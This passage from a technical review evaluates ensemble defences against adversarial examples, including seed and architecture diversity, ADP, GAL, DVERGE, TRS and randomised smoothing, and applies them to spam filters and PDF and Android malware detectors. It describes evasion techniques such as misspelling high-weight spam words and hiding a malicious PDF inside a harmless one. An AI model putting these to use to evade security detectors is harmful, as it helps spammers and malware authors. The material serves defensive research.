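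None of the three sources of diversity has been shown to make an ensemble of ordinary networks reliably robust against an attacker with full knowledge of it. Bagging did best in the only direct comparison, but its clearest lead was under FGSM, which may overstate robustness. In Mahmood and colleagues' CIFAR-10 ensemble, the Big Transfer network kept 85.2% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD with the same budget. Their pair of networks with different architectures kept 26% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but without results for a pair that differs only in seed under the same attack, we can't tell how much of that is due to architecture.

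Some newer evaluations still test only attackers with limited knowledge. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), a study of network intrusion detection systems, found that bagged and boosted ensembles with adversarial training were the strongest of the defences it tested. That result applies to transfer attacks and doesn't show how the ensembles would perform against an attacker who knows their members.

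A single adversarially trained model can also do well against attackers who lack access to its gradients. In *RobustBlack* (2024), the best such attack succeeded 79.04% of the time against an ordinary model and 16.06% against an adversarially trained one. A diverse ensemble of ordinary networks should therefore be compared with one adversarially trained network as well as one ordinary network.

### What a credible test needs

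*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises the advice that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019 for testing any defence. The tester should adapt the attack to the defence, use several different kinds of attack and check that each has converged. For an ensemble, this leads to some more specific requirements:

- The attack should suit the combining rule. For probability averaging, that means using the loss of the averaged probability. For voting or random selection, the attack should stop spending its budget on members it has already fooled.
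- The tester should try several ways of combining the gradients, tune the weights separately for each ensemble, and spend the same effort on every ensemble. Otherwise, ensembles of different architectures may look safer merely because their gradients are harder to balance.
- FGSM alone is not enough, and iterative attacks should continue until more steps no longer lower the accuracy. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), which compares combinations of attacks with a standard suite, the results for every model were still changing when the budget rose from 8,000 to 12,000 queries.
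- At least one attack should work without gradients, especially if some members round their inputs or are decision trees.
- The strongest member should face the same attacks alone, with the same budget.

AutoAttack, the most common standard suite, covers part of this list. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and one that uses only queries. Such a suite may be close to sufficient for a single defended network. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) found that using 17 attacks instead of one changed the measured robustness of the leading CIFAR-10 defences by less than one percentage point. For the random ensemble on CIFAR-10, replacing one attack with a better suited one changed measured robustness by 20 points, so an ensemble's score on a standard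 suite is much less trustworthy than a single network's.

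## Ensembles trained to resist attack

New seeds, bootstrap samples and different architectures leave it to chance whether ensemble members share weaknesses. A developer can instead train for diversity by adding a loss term that penalises similarity between members. Papers that propose such a term usually compare it with an ordinary ensemble whose members differ only in their seeds. These comparisons therefore also show how well seed diversity alone resists stronger attacks than those Strauss and colleagues used.

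### What each method penalises

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, proposed adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) training, which penalises members for agreeing about the wrong classes. For each training image, ADP takes the probabilities that member $i$ gives to the wrong classes and rescales them into a vector $v_i$ of length 1. The diversity of $k$ members is then

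$$D = \det\left(V^\top V\right), \qquad V = (v_1, \dots, v_k)$$

For two members whose vectors have a cosine of $c$, this is $1 - c^2$. It is 0 if both divide the probability they assign to wrong classes in the same proportions, and 1 if they assign it to entirely different wrong classes. All members can still agree on the correct class. If an attack fools several of them, they should predict different wrong classes and so be less likely to outweigh the other members.

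Training minimises

$$\sum_i J_i - \alpha H(\bar p) - \beta \log D$$

where $J_i$ is the loss of member $i$ and $H(\bar p)$ is the entropy of the average prediction. Pang and colleagues prove that the diversity term has no effect on the best solution without the entropy term, because every member then gives the correct class a probability of 1 and has no doubt left to spread. With three members, ten classes and $\alpha = 2$, their formula for the ideal solution gives the correct class about 59%. Each member splits the rest equally among three wrong classes that no other member uses.

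ADP needs at least as many wrong classes as members. With two classes there is only one wrong class, so every $v_i$ is 1 and $D$ is always zero. Guo and colleagues later used a related idea, training members to give orthogonal predictions on adversarial inputs to raise both gradient diversity and cross diversity.

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, penalise aligned input gradients instead. Their gradient alignment loss (GAL) is

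$$\log \sum_{i<j} \exp\left(\cos\left(\nabla_x J_i, \nabla_x J_j\right)\right)$$

which is a smooth stand-in for the largest cosine between any two members. Two members could in principle reach a cosine of −1, but larger ensembles cannot. The sum of $k$ vectors of length 1 cannot have a negative squared length, so the average cosine is at least $-1/(k-1)$, or −0.25 for five members.

The training method in *TRS* uses the absolute value of the cosine, so that the ideal is a right angle. If two gradients point in opposite directions, any small change that hurts one member helps the other, and *TRS* treats this as contradiction, not diversity. Following the bound described earlier, TRS also penalises a lack of smoothness. For each pair of members, the penalty is

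$$\lambda_a \left|\cos\left(\nabla_x J_i, \nabla_x J_j\right)\right| + \lambda_b \max_{\|\hat x - x\|_\infty \le r}\left(\|\nabla J_i(\hat x)\|_2 + \|\nabla J_j(\hat x)\|_2\right)$$

The second term searches the neighbourhood of each training image for the point with the steepest losses and makes them flatter there.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, a different team from the one behind TRS, try to separate the non-robust features that members rely on. Suppose that $x$ is a picture of a dog and $x_s$ is a picture of a cat. For member $j$, DVERGE looks for an image close to the cat picture that produces nearly the same signals as the dog picture in one of the member's hidden layers, $h_j$:

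$$z = \arg\min_{\|z - x_s\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left\|h_j(z) - h_j(x)\right\|_2^2$$

A person still sees a cat in $z$, but member $j$ treats it as a dog. DVERGE then trains every other member to label $z$ as a cat, and repeats this with each member in the role of $j$. Deng and Mu write the original loss as an ordinary classification loss plus the loss on $z$, but the practical version drops the ordinary loss because $z$ is close enough to $x_s$ for the members to learn to recognize cats from it. No member trains on adversarial examples made against itself, so each can keep using non-robust features if the others use different ones.

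### New seeds under stronger attacks

Yang and colleagues tested these ideas on CIFAR-10 with ensembles of ResNet-20, a 20-layer network with skip connections. For the transfer attack, they trained ordinary substitute ensembles of three, five and eight members and made 30 altered versions of each image. They counted an image as correct only if the ensemble classified all 30 versions correctly. For the full-knowledge attack, they ran 50 steps of PGD on the whole ensemble from five random starts.

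The table gives accuracy for ensembles of three. The budgets of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 are on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 and correspond to about 2.6, 5.1 and 7.7 on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Training | Unaltered | Transfer, 0.01 | Transfer, 0.03 | Full knowledge, 0.01 | Full knowledge, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New seeds only | 93.9% | 9.6% | 0% | 1.1% | 0% |
| ADP | 92.8% | 20.9% | 0% | 9.3% | 0.4% |
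| GAL | 88.3% | 76.6% | 39.8% | 9.3% | 0.3% |
| DVERGE | 91.3% | 83.2% | 51.0% | 37.4% | 10.2% |
| TRS | 86.7% | 82.3% | 65.8% | 50.5% | 15.1% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 76.3% | 73.2% | 69.1% | 59.2% |

The TRS row comes from *TRS*, which used a similar but slightly weaker transfer attack. That paper's figures for DVERGE are within about a point of those in the table, so the comparison is reasonable.

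New seeds gave almost no protection. Under the full-knowledge attack at a budget of 0.01, increasing the ensemble from three to eight members raised accuracy only from 1.1% to 2.8%. Keeping the trained members secret helped a little at 0.01, where accuracy under the transfer attack was 9.6%, but at 0.02 it was only 0.1%. The transfer attacker knew the data, architecture and training recipe but not the seeds, so these results directly measure how little hiding the seeds helps.

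These accuracies are far below the 33% that Strauss and colleagues' seed ensemble kept under FGSM with the average gradient, at a budget of 0.03. The networks differed, but much of the gap is probably due to FGSM being a weaker attack. Pang and colleagues also used three ResNet-20s as a baseline, which kept 36.5% accuracy under FGSM and 6.6% under ten steps of PGD, both at a budget of 0.02. A longer attack would probably have reduced the accuracy of all Strauss and colleagues' ordinary ensembles to near zero, including the bagged one. The bagged ensemble might still have been the most accurate, but by too little to matter in practice.

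A weak attack can also exaggerate the benefit of extra members. Pang and colleagues found that going from three to five members raised the baseline's accuracy under PGD at 0.01 from 23.4% to 37.4%. Yang and colleagues, who used 50 steps and five starts, found that it rose from 1.1% to 1.8%. The two teams trained their networks with different optimizers, so the attack may not account for all of the difference between these gains. Neither team reports results for a single network under the same attacks, so we can't tell how much the second and third members contributed.

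### The re-test of ADP

Pang and colleagues reported that ADP raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD from 23.4% to 48.4% at a budget of 0.01, and from 6.6% to 30.4% at 0.02. But their attack took ten steps, each one tenth of the budget, so it had no spare steps to make up for any that reversed direction. The eight-step attack of Strauss and colleagues had the same limitation.

Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry re-tested ADP in 2020. As *TRS* summarises the outcome, an ADP ensemble is vulnerable to attacks that run long enough to converge. *TRS* also varied the number of PGD steps in its own tests on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.01:

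| Steps | ADP | GAL | DVERGE | TRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.0% | 8.3% | 37.1% | 50.5% |
| 500 | 3.5% | 7.8% | 35.8% | 50.3% |
| 1,000 | 2.9% | 7.8% | 35.7% | 50.2% |

In the 50-step test by Yang and colleagues, the claimed gain of 25 points at this budget therefore shrank to about 8 points over the seed baseline. More steps would probably remove most of the remaining gain. The other three methods lost little accuracy after the first 50 steps.

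Results for an eight-member ADP ensemble also suggest that the full-knowledge attack missed adversarial examples. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble kept 4.9% accuracy against that attack but only 0.4% against the transfer attack. The better-informed attack also did less damage in the BIM tests of Strauss and colleagues. Yang and colleagues suspect that ADP obscures the gradients without removing the adversarial examples.

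Most of the original gain did not depend on the diversity term. Pang and colleagues also trained an ensemble with the entropy term alone, which acts much like label smoothing, a common technique that discourages complete confidence. That ensemble reached 43.2% at a budget of 0.01, and the diversity term added only 5.2 points. The two effects are hard to separate completely, because the entropy term also made the members' wrong-class predictions more diverse.

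The weak attack also made ADP look misleadingly close to adversarial training in robustness. At a budget of 0.02, Pang and colleagues measured 30.4% accuracy for ADP and 32.8% for an ensemble adversarially trained on PGD examples. Under the longer attack by Yang and colleagues, the corresponding figures were 0.4% and 59.2%, though the adversarial training recipes differed.

### Low transfer without robustness

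DVERGE almost eliminated pairwise transfer. Yang and colleagues found that, in ensembles of three at a budget of 0.03, only 3% to 6% of successful attacks on one member fooled another. The rate was 60% to 70% with ADP, and more than 80% between two of the three members with GAL.

Yet the full-knowledge attack at the same budget reduced the DVERGE ensemble's accuracy to 2.2%. Nearly every image had a perturbation that defeated the ensemble, even though attacks on single members almost never found one. The two linear classifiers at right angles illustrated the same gap, and this is its clearest case among deep networks. Yang and colleagues expected low accuracy under this attack because DVERGE makes the members' weaknesses differ but does not remove them.

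DVERGE is more useful against an attacker without access to the members. At a budget of 0.03, it kept 51.0% accuracy against the transfer attack, while the seed baseline kept none. When the attacker also trained her substitute ensembles with DVERGE, the defending ensemble's accuracy fell to 23.8%. For GAL, the same change lowered accuracy from 39.8% to 13.8%. So the protection depends partly on the attacker not knowing, or not copying, the training method.

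Adding members helped DVERGE ensembles much more than ensembles that differed only in seed. Going from three members to eight raised DVERGE's accuracy against the full-knowledge attack at a perturbation size of 0.01 from 37.4% to 56.5%, while the seed baseline gained 1.7 points. But as members are added, it becomes difficult to prevent attacks from transferring between every pair. In one ensemble of five with a larger training budget, 79% of attacks on the second member fooled the fourth.

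Reducing transfer further did not always make the ensemble more robust. Yang and colleagues compared versions of DVERGE that took the features from different layers. Deep layers led to lower transfer between members, but early layers made each member harder to fool on its own, and the ensemble benefited more from that:

| Source of the features | Transfer attack, 0.03 | Full knowledge, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
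| First block of layers | 50.7% | 39.3% |
| Last block of layers | 32.8% | 31.0% |

*TRS* provides stronger evidence that the members' own robustness matters, because it tests its two penalties separately. The table shows accuracy against full-knowledge attacks.

| Penalty | MNIST, PGD, 0.15 | CIFAR-10, PGD, 0.02 | CIFAR-10, FGSM, 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.0% |
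| Lack of smoothness only | 80.7% | 13.8% | 9.3% |
| Both | 85.1% | 15.1% | 24.9% |

Under PGD attack, making the members' gradients orthogonal did not help on its own, but it added 4.4 and 1.3 points to an ensemble that was already smooth. Smoothness is a property of each member separately, so most of the robustness of TRS comes from stronger members rather than from differences between them.

The FGSM results would support the opposite conclusion. The ensemble with only the similarity penalty kept 35.0% accuracy under FGSM, the best of the three, even though PGD with half the budget fooled it on every image. Strauss and colleagues relied heavily on FGSM in their direct comparison, so there is serious reason to doubt that bagging's lead there reflects fewer shared weaknesses.

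Part of GAL's reported gain may likewise come from noisy training images rather than from changes in gradient directions. Kariyappa and Qureshi trained their diverse ensembles on additional images with Gaussian noise. They describe the baseline only as an ensemble without the penalty, so it may not have been trained on such images. In experiments by Strauss and colleagues, noise alone raised accuracy under attack by 4.5 to 26 points. Isolating the effect of the gradient penalty would require a baseline trained on the same noisy images.

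### Adversarial training of the whole ensemble

Adversarial training made ensembles far more robust to an attacker with full knowledge than any of the diversity penalties did. At a budget of 0.03, the adversarially trained ensemble of Yang and colleagues kept 48.2% accuracy, compared with 2.2% for the DVERGE ensemble. But adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 93.9% to 77.2%. It took 11.5 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 10.5 hours for DVERGE and one hour for the seed baseline.

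A developer can adversarially train an ensemble by training each member against attacks on itself and then combining the members, or by generating attacks against the combined output and training all members on them as one system. Grefenstette and colleagues compared the two methods and found that the robustness came from adversarially training the ensemble as a whole, not from combining adversarially trained members. They also found that training several small networks this way used a computing budget more efficiently than training one larger network.

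For an ensemble that averages probabilities, a simple inequality helps to explain the difference. Let $p_i(x+\delta)$ be the probability that member $i$ gives to the correct class. Then

$$\max_\delta \left[-\log \frac{1}{k}\sum_i p_i(x+\delta)\right] \le \max_\delta \frac{1}{k}\sum_i J_i(x+\delta) \le \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \max_{\delta_i} J_i(x+\delta_i)$$

The first step holds because the loss of an average probability is never greater than the average of the losses. The second holds because the right-hand side allows a different perturbation for each member. Separate adversarial training lowers the right-hand side, so it uses capacity to defend against an attacker who could give each member a different altered image. Training the ensemble as one system lowers the left-hand side directly, so a member can remain weak against some perturbation as long as the others outweigh it.

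Yang and colleagues also got their best results for plain adversarial training by attacking the whole ensemble. When they combined adversarial training with DVERGE, however, training on attacks against each member separately worked better, so the advantage of attacking the whole ensemble may depend on the other terms in the loss.

Adding trained diversity to adversarial training had mixed results. With three members, DVERGE raised accuracy on unaltered images from 77.2% to 81.4% and accuracy against the full-knowledge attack at a perturbation size of 0.01 from 69.1% to 71.4%. At 0.03, however, it lowered accuracy from 48.2% to 44.1% with three members and from 48.9% to 40.8% with eight. Yang and colleagues suggest that a network of limited capacity has less room for robust features if it must also learn diverse non-robust ones. The DVERGE loss adds a term for every other member, so diversity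 carries more weight in larger ensembles.

*TRS* reports a similarly small effect, measured over the images the ensemble classified correctly before the attack. Adding its penalties to an adversarially trained ensemble of three raised accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 from 88.4% to 90.7% at a budget of 0.01, and from 76.1% to 76.6% at 0.02. The gain is small partly because adversarial training already makes the members smoother, which was most of what the TRS penalties achieved on their own.

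### Certified robustness

Unlike a test against particular attacks, randomised smoothing can provide a guarantee. The system adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent answer. If the classifier gives that answer with probability $p > 1/2$, no change smaller than

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

in Euclidean distance can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 90\%$, the guaranteed radius is 0.32. In practice the system estimates $p$ from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence and not with certainty.

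An ensemble can enlarge this radius without any disagreement on the original input. Suppose that there are two classes and that each member's margin in favour of the correct one is normally distributed under the noise, with the same mean and variance for every member. If the margins of any two members have a correlation of $\rho$, averaging $k$ members multiplies the standard deviation by $\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/k}$ and leaves the mean unchanged. The radius becomes

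$$R_k = \frac{R_1}{\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}}}$$

With ten members, the radius of 0.32 grows to 0.43 if $\rho = 0.5$ but only to 0.34 if $\rho = 0.9$. The gain comes from averaging out the members' separate reactions to noise. The members don't need different adversarial examples, and the guarantee holds even if an attacker searches for a shared one.

Horváth and colleagues studied smoothed ensembles of networks that differ in their seeds, and attribute the gain to this reduction in variance. Seed diversity therefore benefits ensembles whose members already tolerate noise. Resampling the training data or varying the architecture could reduce $\rho$ further, but either would shrink the radius if it lowered the average margin more than it reduced the spread.

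### What seeds and architectures add to robust members

In Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained ensembles, adding members with new seeds adds little robustness against a full-knowledge attack. The attack budget in this table is 0.03.

| Members | Unaltered | Full knowledge | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77.2% | 48.2% | 62.4% |
| 5 | 78.6% | 48.5% | 61.7% |
| 8 | 79.4% | 48.9% | 61.6% |

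Adding five members raised accuracy under attack by 0.7 percentage points and accuracy on unaltered images by 2.2 points. The larger ensemble classified more images correctly but was no better at resisting attacks on the images it could classify. Yang and colleagues trained these members as one system, so separately trained members might behave differently.

Kariyappa and Qureshi provide an incidental comparison of architectures. They tested ensembles of five networks with the same design and one mixed ensemble of two ResNets of different depths and three small convolutional networks of two designs. They also trained versions of each ensemble on FGSM examples made against a fixed, previously trained network. The attacker always used a substitute ensemble with the same architectures as the target. The table gives each ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the most damaging of five transfer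 attacks, at a budget of 0.03.

| Training | Five Conv-4 | Five ResNet-20 | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.8% | 8.6% | 10.6% |
| GAL | 35.0% | 50.0% | 42.4% |
| FGSM examples | 59.9% | 65.9% | 66.9% |
| FGSM examples and GAL | 66.9% | 71.3% | 69.2% |

The choice of architecture mattered more than mixing architectures. Compared with the better of the two single-architecture ensembles, mixing raised accuracy by about two points with ordinary training and one point with training on FGSM examples. With GAL, the mixed ensemble did worse than the five ResNets. At an attack budget of 0.09, the mixed ensemble trained on FGSM examples kept 27.9% accuracy, compared with 30.5% for the ResNets and 38.6% for the Conv-4 networks.

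These are single results without error bars, and all the architectures are convolutional. An attacker who did not know the architectures might have had less success against the mixed ensemble. An ensemble of a convolutional network and a transformer, both adversarially trained, would better test how much different architectures can add to robustness.

None of these papers tests bagging with robust members. Bagging could harm them more than ordinarily trained members, because robust features are harder to learn and each bagged member has fewer distinct images to learn them from. New seeds added less than a point in the full-knowledge test at 0.03, so bagging would have to reduce shared weaknesses considerably to make up for even a small loss in each member's robustness.

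## Spam, malware and other security detectors

Most of the ensembles discussed so far classify images, where the attacker can change every pixel slightly. Spammers and malware authors have more to gain from evasion, but they can change only some words of a message or some parts of a file, and the altered version must still serve its purpose.

### Evening out a spam filter's weights

In *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) questioned the common argument that ensembles are safer because an attacker has to evade several classifiers. They cited evidence that faking a single biometric trait can defeat a system that checks several. They then tested another way that combining classifiers might help.

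A linear spam filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message and flags it if the total is high enough. If a few words have most of the weight, a spammer can evade the filter by misspelling only those. Kolcz and Teo proposed spreading the weight more evenly, so that the spammer has to change more words.

Averaging several filters can have this effect. Suppose a message contains four typical spam words and a filter flags any total above 3.5.

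| Filter | Weights of the four words | Words the spammer must change | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 5, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Second member | 1, 5, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Average of the two | 3, 3, 1, 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Equal weights | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3 | 1.00 |

Misspelling the first word lowers the first member's total from 8 to 3, which is enough to evade that member. The average total across the ensemble is then 5, which is still too high to evade the ensemble, so the spammer has to misspell the second word too.

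The last column uses the measure of Biggio and colleagues. Let $F(k)$ be the share of the total absolute weight that the $k$ largest weights carry. For $n$ features, the evenness is

$$E = \frac{2}{n-1}\left(n - \sum_{k=1}^{n} F(k)\right)$$

It is 0 if one feature carries all the weight and 1 if all features carry the same weight.

This benefit comes from more even weights, not from disagreement between members. The average of several linear classifiers is itself a linear classifier, so a single filter with weights 3, 3, 1 and 1 would be exactly as hard to evade as the averaged pair. Members need different weights for averaging to even them out, but their decisions don't have to differ. Ten identical copies of the filter with equal weights would never disagree, yet they would be harder to evade than the averaged pair.

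Biggio and colleagues trained logistic regression and linear support vector machines (SVMs) on 20,000 emails, using the presence or absence of 20,000 words as features, and tested them on the next 20,000 emails. They also used both methods to set the weights for 549 of the yes-or-no tests that the spam filter SpamAssassin combines. Their ensembles had 5, 10 or 20 members, each trained on a bootstrap sample or on a random subset of the features. In the main attack, the spammer knows all the weights and makes the feature changes that lower the score most.

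| Features and classifier | Evenness: single | Evenness: bagging | Evenness: feature subsets | Bagging more robust than single? | Feature subsets more robust than single? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, logistic regression | 0.31 | 0.33–0.35 | 0.26–0.34 | always | slightly, with 10 or 20 members |
| Words, SVM | 0.23 | 0.25–0.27 | 0.19–0.25 | always | never |
| SpamAssassin, logistic regression | 0.20 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.21–0.29 | about the same | almost always |
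| SpamAssassin, SVM | 0.15 | 0.13–0.16 | 0.18–0.43 | about the same | almost always |

Bagging made both word-based classifiers harder to evade without reducing their accuracy on unaltered email, but it did not help SpamAssassin. Nine of SpamAssassin's tests are much more informative than the others, and every bagged member has access to those nine and probably relies on them heavily. Random feature subsets leave some of them out, which forces members to put weight on other tests. More even weights don't fully explain resistance to evasion, though, because on the word task, larger ensembles of SVMs with feature subsets had slightly more even weights than smaller ones but were no harder to evade.

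SpamAssassin's developers tune its default weights by hand to make it more robust. Those weights, with an evenness of 0.60, resisted the attack better than the single classifiers and the bagged ensembles did. Ensembles built on feature subsets matched them only when the spammer changed many features. So one carefully weighted filter can do as well as an ensemble here. New seeds would not add diversity to the SVMs, because their training has a single solution.

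The gains on the word task were also small compared with the effect of the spammer's knowledge. A spammer who knew the exact weights could seriously damage logistic regression and its ensembles by changing fewer than 20 words, while one who chose words at random had to change more than 400 to do the same damage.

### A split vote as a warning

An ensemble can also help when its majority vote fails to stop an attack. In *When a Tree Falls*, Smutz and Stavrou (2016) studied PDFrate, which detects malicious PDF files from 202 features of their structure and metadata. PDFrate is a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees that each train on a random resample of the training data and consider only a random selection of features at each split.

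Let $v$ be the share of trees that vote "malicious". Smutz and Stavrou define the agreement between the trees as

$$A = 2\left|v - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

If agreement is below 50%, meaning $v$ is between 25% and 75%, the detector labels the file uncertain and leaves it for further analysis.

They tested this rule on attacks that add decoy content to a malicious PDF so that it looks harmless. The attacker tries several versions on a local imitation of PDFrate and keeps the best. The imitation is closer to PDFrate if the attacker knows its training data and classifier type as well as its features. Each row of the table covers 100 malicious files.

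| What the attacker knows | Caught by majority vote | Caught or marked uncertain | Passed as harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 28 | 98 | 2 |
| Features and classifier type | 15 | 93 | 7 |
| Features and training data | 26 | 90 | 10 |
| All three | 5 | 67 | 33 |

The forest's majority vote failed against the best-informed attacker, who fooled at least half of the trees with 95 of her 100 files. But for 62 of those files, enough trees still voted "malicious" to trigger a warning. The attacker has to fool about half of the trees to win the vote and about three quarters to avoid the warning. The warning doesn't establish whether the file is malicious, so somebody still has to examine it.

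Examining the files that PDFrate marks as uncertain would mean examining some harmless ones. Smutz and Stavrou ran PDFrate on 100,000 documents from a real network, 273 of them malicious. A version trained on more than 100,000 documents marked 0.46% of the harmless files as uncertain, and a version trained on a public set of 10,000 marked 1.6%. These rates are low, but malware is so rare that both versions marked more harmless files as uncertain (455 and 1,611) than there were malicious files in total.

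Widening the uncertain range catches more attacks but also flags more harmless files. With the better version, 7 of 100 attack files passed as harmless under the standard range of 25% to 75%. None did under a range of 10% to 90%, but the share of harmless files marked uncertain rose to 1.27%.

Smutz and Stavrou also built a random forest to detect Android malware and tested it on malware families left out of its training data. On average, it marked 83% of each new family as malicious or uncertain, while a single linear SVM detected 51%. This comparison overstates the forest's advantage, because the forest also flagged about 4.9% of harmless apps, compared with 1% for the SVM. The SVM would have detected more malware with a lower threshold.

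### When the attacker fools most of the trees

If an attacker gets more than three quarters of the trees to misclassify a malicious file, the warning disappears and the forest labels the file harmless with high agreement. One attack did this by embedding a malicious PDF inside a harmless one. Of 100 such files, 93 passed as harmless with the smaller training set and 81 with the larger one.

PDFrate's public version did not decompress the part of the file that held the hidden document, so none of its features described that document. When Smutz and Stavrou extracted the hidden document, at least 97% of the trees in both versions detected it. The weakness was in the features, which all the trees shared, so new seeds, training samples or architectures would not have helped unless the features also changed.

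An attacker can also aim for high agreement directly. Devos, Perini and colleagues, in *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, tested this on eight datasets, one of them on web spam. They scored each input by

$$1 - |2p - 1|$$

where $p$ is the ensemble's predicted probability of the positive class. If $p$ is simply the share of votes, this is 1 minus the agreement in PDFrate's rule. They measured how well the score separated attacked inputs from ordinary ones by the probability that a random attacked input scores higher than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5.

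| Ensemble | Attacks that stop near the boundary | Attacks that lead to confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Random forest | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Forest trained for robustness | 0.98 | 0.70 |

Disagreement among an ensemble's classifiers is an excellent warning of an attack if the attacker stops as soon as the ensemble misclassifies her sample, but a poor one if she keeps modifying it. This distinction also mattered for how well attacks transferred between image classifiers.

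Devos and colleagues propose a different check. They record which leaf, or end point, an input reaches in every tree, then count how many of these leaves differ from those of the closest match among correctly classified training examples of the predicted class. An attack may make most trees agree, but it often does so through a combination of leaves that no training example produced. The check scored at least 0.93 against both kinds of attack. However, none of the attacks tried to imitate a normal combination of leaves, so the check hasn't been tested against an attacker who knows about it.

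Detectors can also agree on a wrong answer even when no one is attacking them. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), which studies automated triage with several agents, found that 55% to 57% of errors on network intrusion data occurred where the agents agreed. A stronger random forest made the system slightly more accurate but made the agents' errors more correlated, which left less disagreement to warn of mistakes.

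### Different features or different training data

The trees of a random forest differ in both training data and features, so PDFrate's results don't show which of the two produces the useful disagreement. Smutz and Stavrou separated the two sources with ensembles of 100 SVMs. Each SVM received either all the training data and a random subset of the features, or all the features and a random subset of the training data. They tested files that a gradient attack had altered to fool a single SVM.

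| Share of features given to each member | Attack files exposed, of 100 | Harmless files passed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 2 |
| 7.5% | 100 | 41 |
| 10% | 99 | 93 |
| 12.5% | 5 | 94 |

With subsets of the training data, the ensemble called none of the 100 attack files malicious or uncertain, whether each member received 12.5%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the data. Resampling performed much better in the image experiments of Strauss and colleagues, in which bagging did best.

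The feature result depends on a narrow setting, because using 12.5% of the features instead of 10% let almost every attack through. A developer may not know the right share before an attack. The attacker also targeted a single SVM with all the features, and might have done better against the ensemble by computing an attack on all its members.

Using different features may still help more in spam and malware detection than in image classification. Suppose two filters read separate sets of words, and a spammer can evade either one by changing three words. Evading both takes six changes, so using different features makes evasion harder when the limit counts changed features. Under the max norm, by contrast, reading separate pixels gives two image classifiers no such protection, as an earlier example showed. Different seeds and bootstrap samples are less likely to provide this protection because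 they leave every member with the same features.

### Varied recurrent networks for malware

In *Waste not*, Marques, Rhode and Gashi (2021) combined 37 neural networks left over from a search for good training settings. The networks are recurrent, so they process a sequence one step at a time. Each receives ten measurements per second while a program runs, such as processor use and network traffic. The test set had 1,925 malicious and 2,141 harmless programs. None was designed to evade these particular networks, so the results concern ordinary errors.

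Instead of using a majority vote, a security team can raise an alarm if any detector does, or only if all do. Marques and colleagues report the average share of malware detected under the first rule and of harmless programs passed under the second. For pairs, the share of malware detected under the second rule and of harmless programs passed under the first can be calculated exactly from the members' individual rates, because the detection rates of two members add up to the rate for "either" plus the rate for "both".

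| Rule | Malware missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 45.2% | 17.5% |
| Alarm if either of two raises one | 35.1% | 23.1% |
| Alarm only if both of two raise one | 55.3% | 12.0% |

With ten networks, the "any" rule missed 16.6% of malware and the "all" rule gave false alarms on 3.8% of harmless programs, but each rule greatly increased the other kind of error. If the networks' misses had been independent, the "any" rule would have missed less than 0.1% of malware. All 37 networks missed the same 101 malicious programs, so no combination of the networks could have caught them under these rules. Majority voting mainly eliminated the best and worst results.

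Marques and colleagues found that, of the settings that varied, the observation time before classification and the optimizer used to train the network mattered most. The network's depth and width had little or no consistent effect. A plausible explanation they give for the effect of observation time is that some malware acts at once and then looks normal, while other malware waits before acting.

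But both settings also changed how well the individual networks performed. The network with the shortest observation time detected 90% of malware by itself, more than the 83% that the average group of ten detected under the "any" rule. The three with the longest observation times detected only about 21%. A group with widely spaced observation times is more likely to include the network with the shortest one, which could explain much of the group's advantage. Marques and colleagues likewise say the optimizer result mostly shows that Adam is the better optimizer for this task.

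### Attacks carried between malware detectors

Two studies of evasion support using different architectures, at least against an attacker without access to the target model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers a developer who releases one model and runs another. When the two had different architectures, attacks on the released model transferred notably less often and required more changes to the file. The attacker recovered some of this loss by training several substitute models with different depths, filter sizes and layer widths and attacking them all at once, as attackers of image classifiers can also do.

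*On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024) goes further and argues that attacks on malware detectors generally don't transfer, unlike attacks on image classifiers. In its experiments, programs altered to evade MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, generally didn't fool other detectors. The paper concludes that an ensemble of detectors would stop such an attack. This conclusion is reasonable when a program is altered to fool one detector, but it doesn't extend to an attacker who targets all of them, as the image experiments showed when the attacker had full knowledge.

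Security detectors often differ in their features as well as their design. A network that reads raw bytes and a forest that counts elements of a document receive different information about the same file, and that alone could explain why attacks rarely transfer between them. A brief search found no malware study that compares bootstrap samples with different model families under the same attack.

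### Weights and functions in AdROD

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of difference under one attack, though in object detection for self-driving cars. The attacker sticks a printed patch on a stop sign so that the car's detector misses the sign. AdROD generates ten new detectors for each camera frame by adding changes, computed from random noise, to a trained detector's weights.

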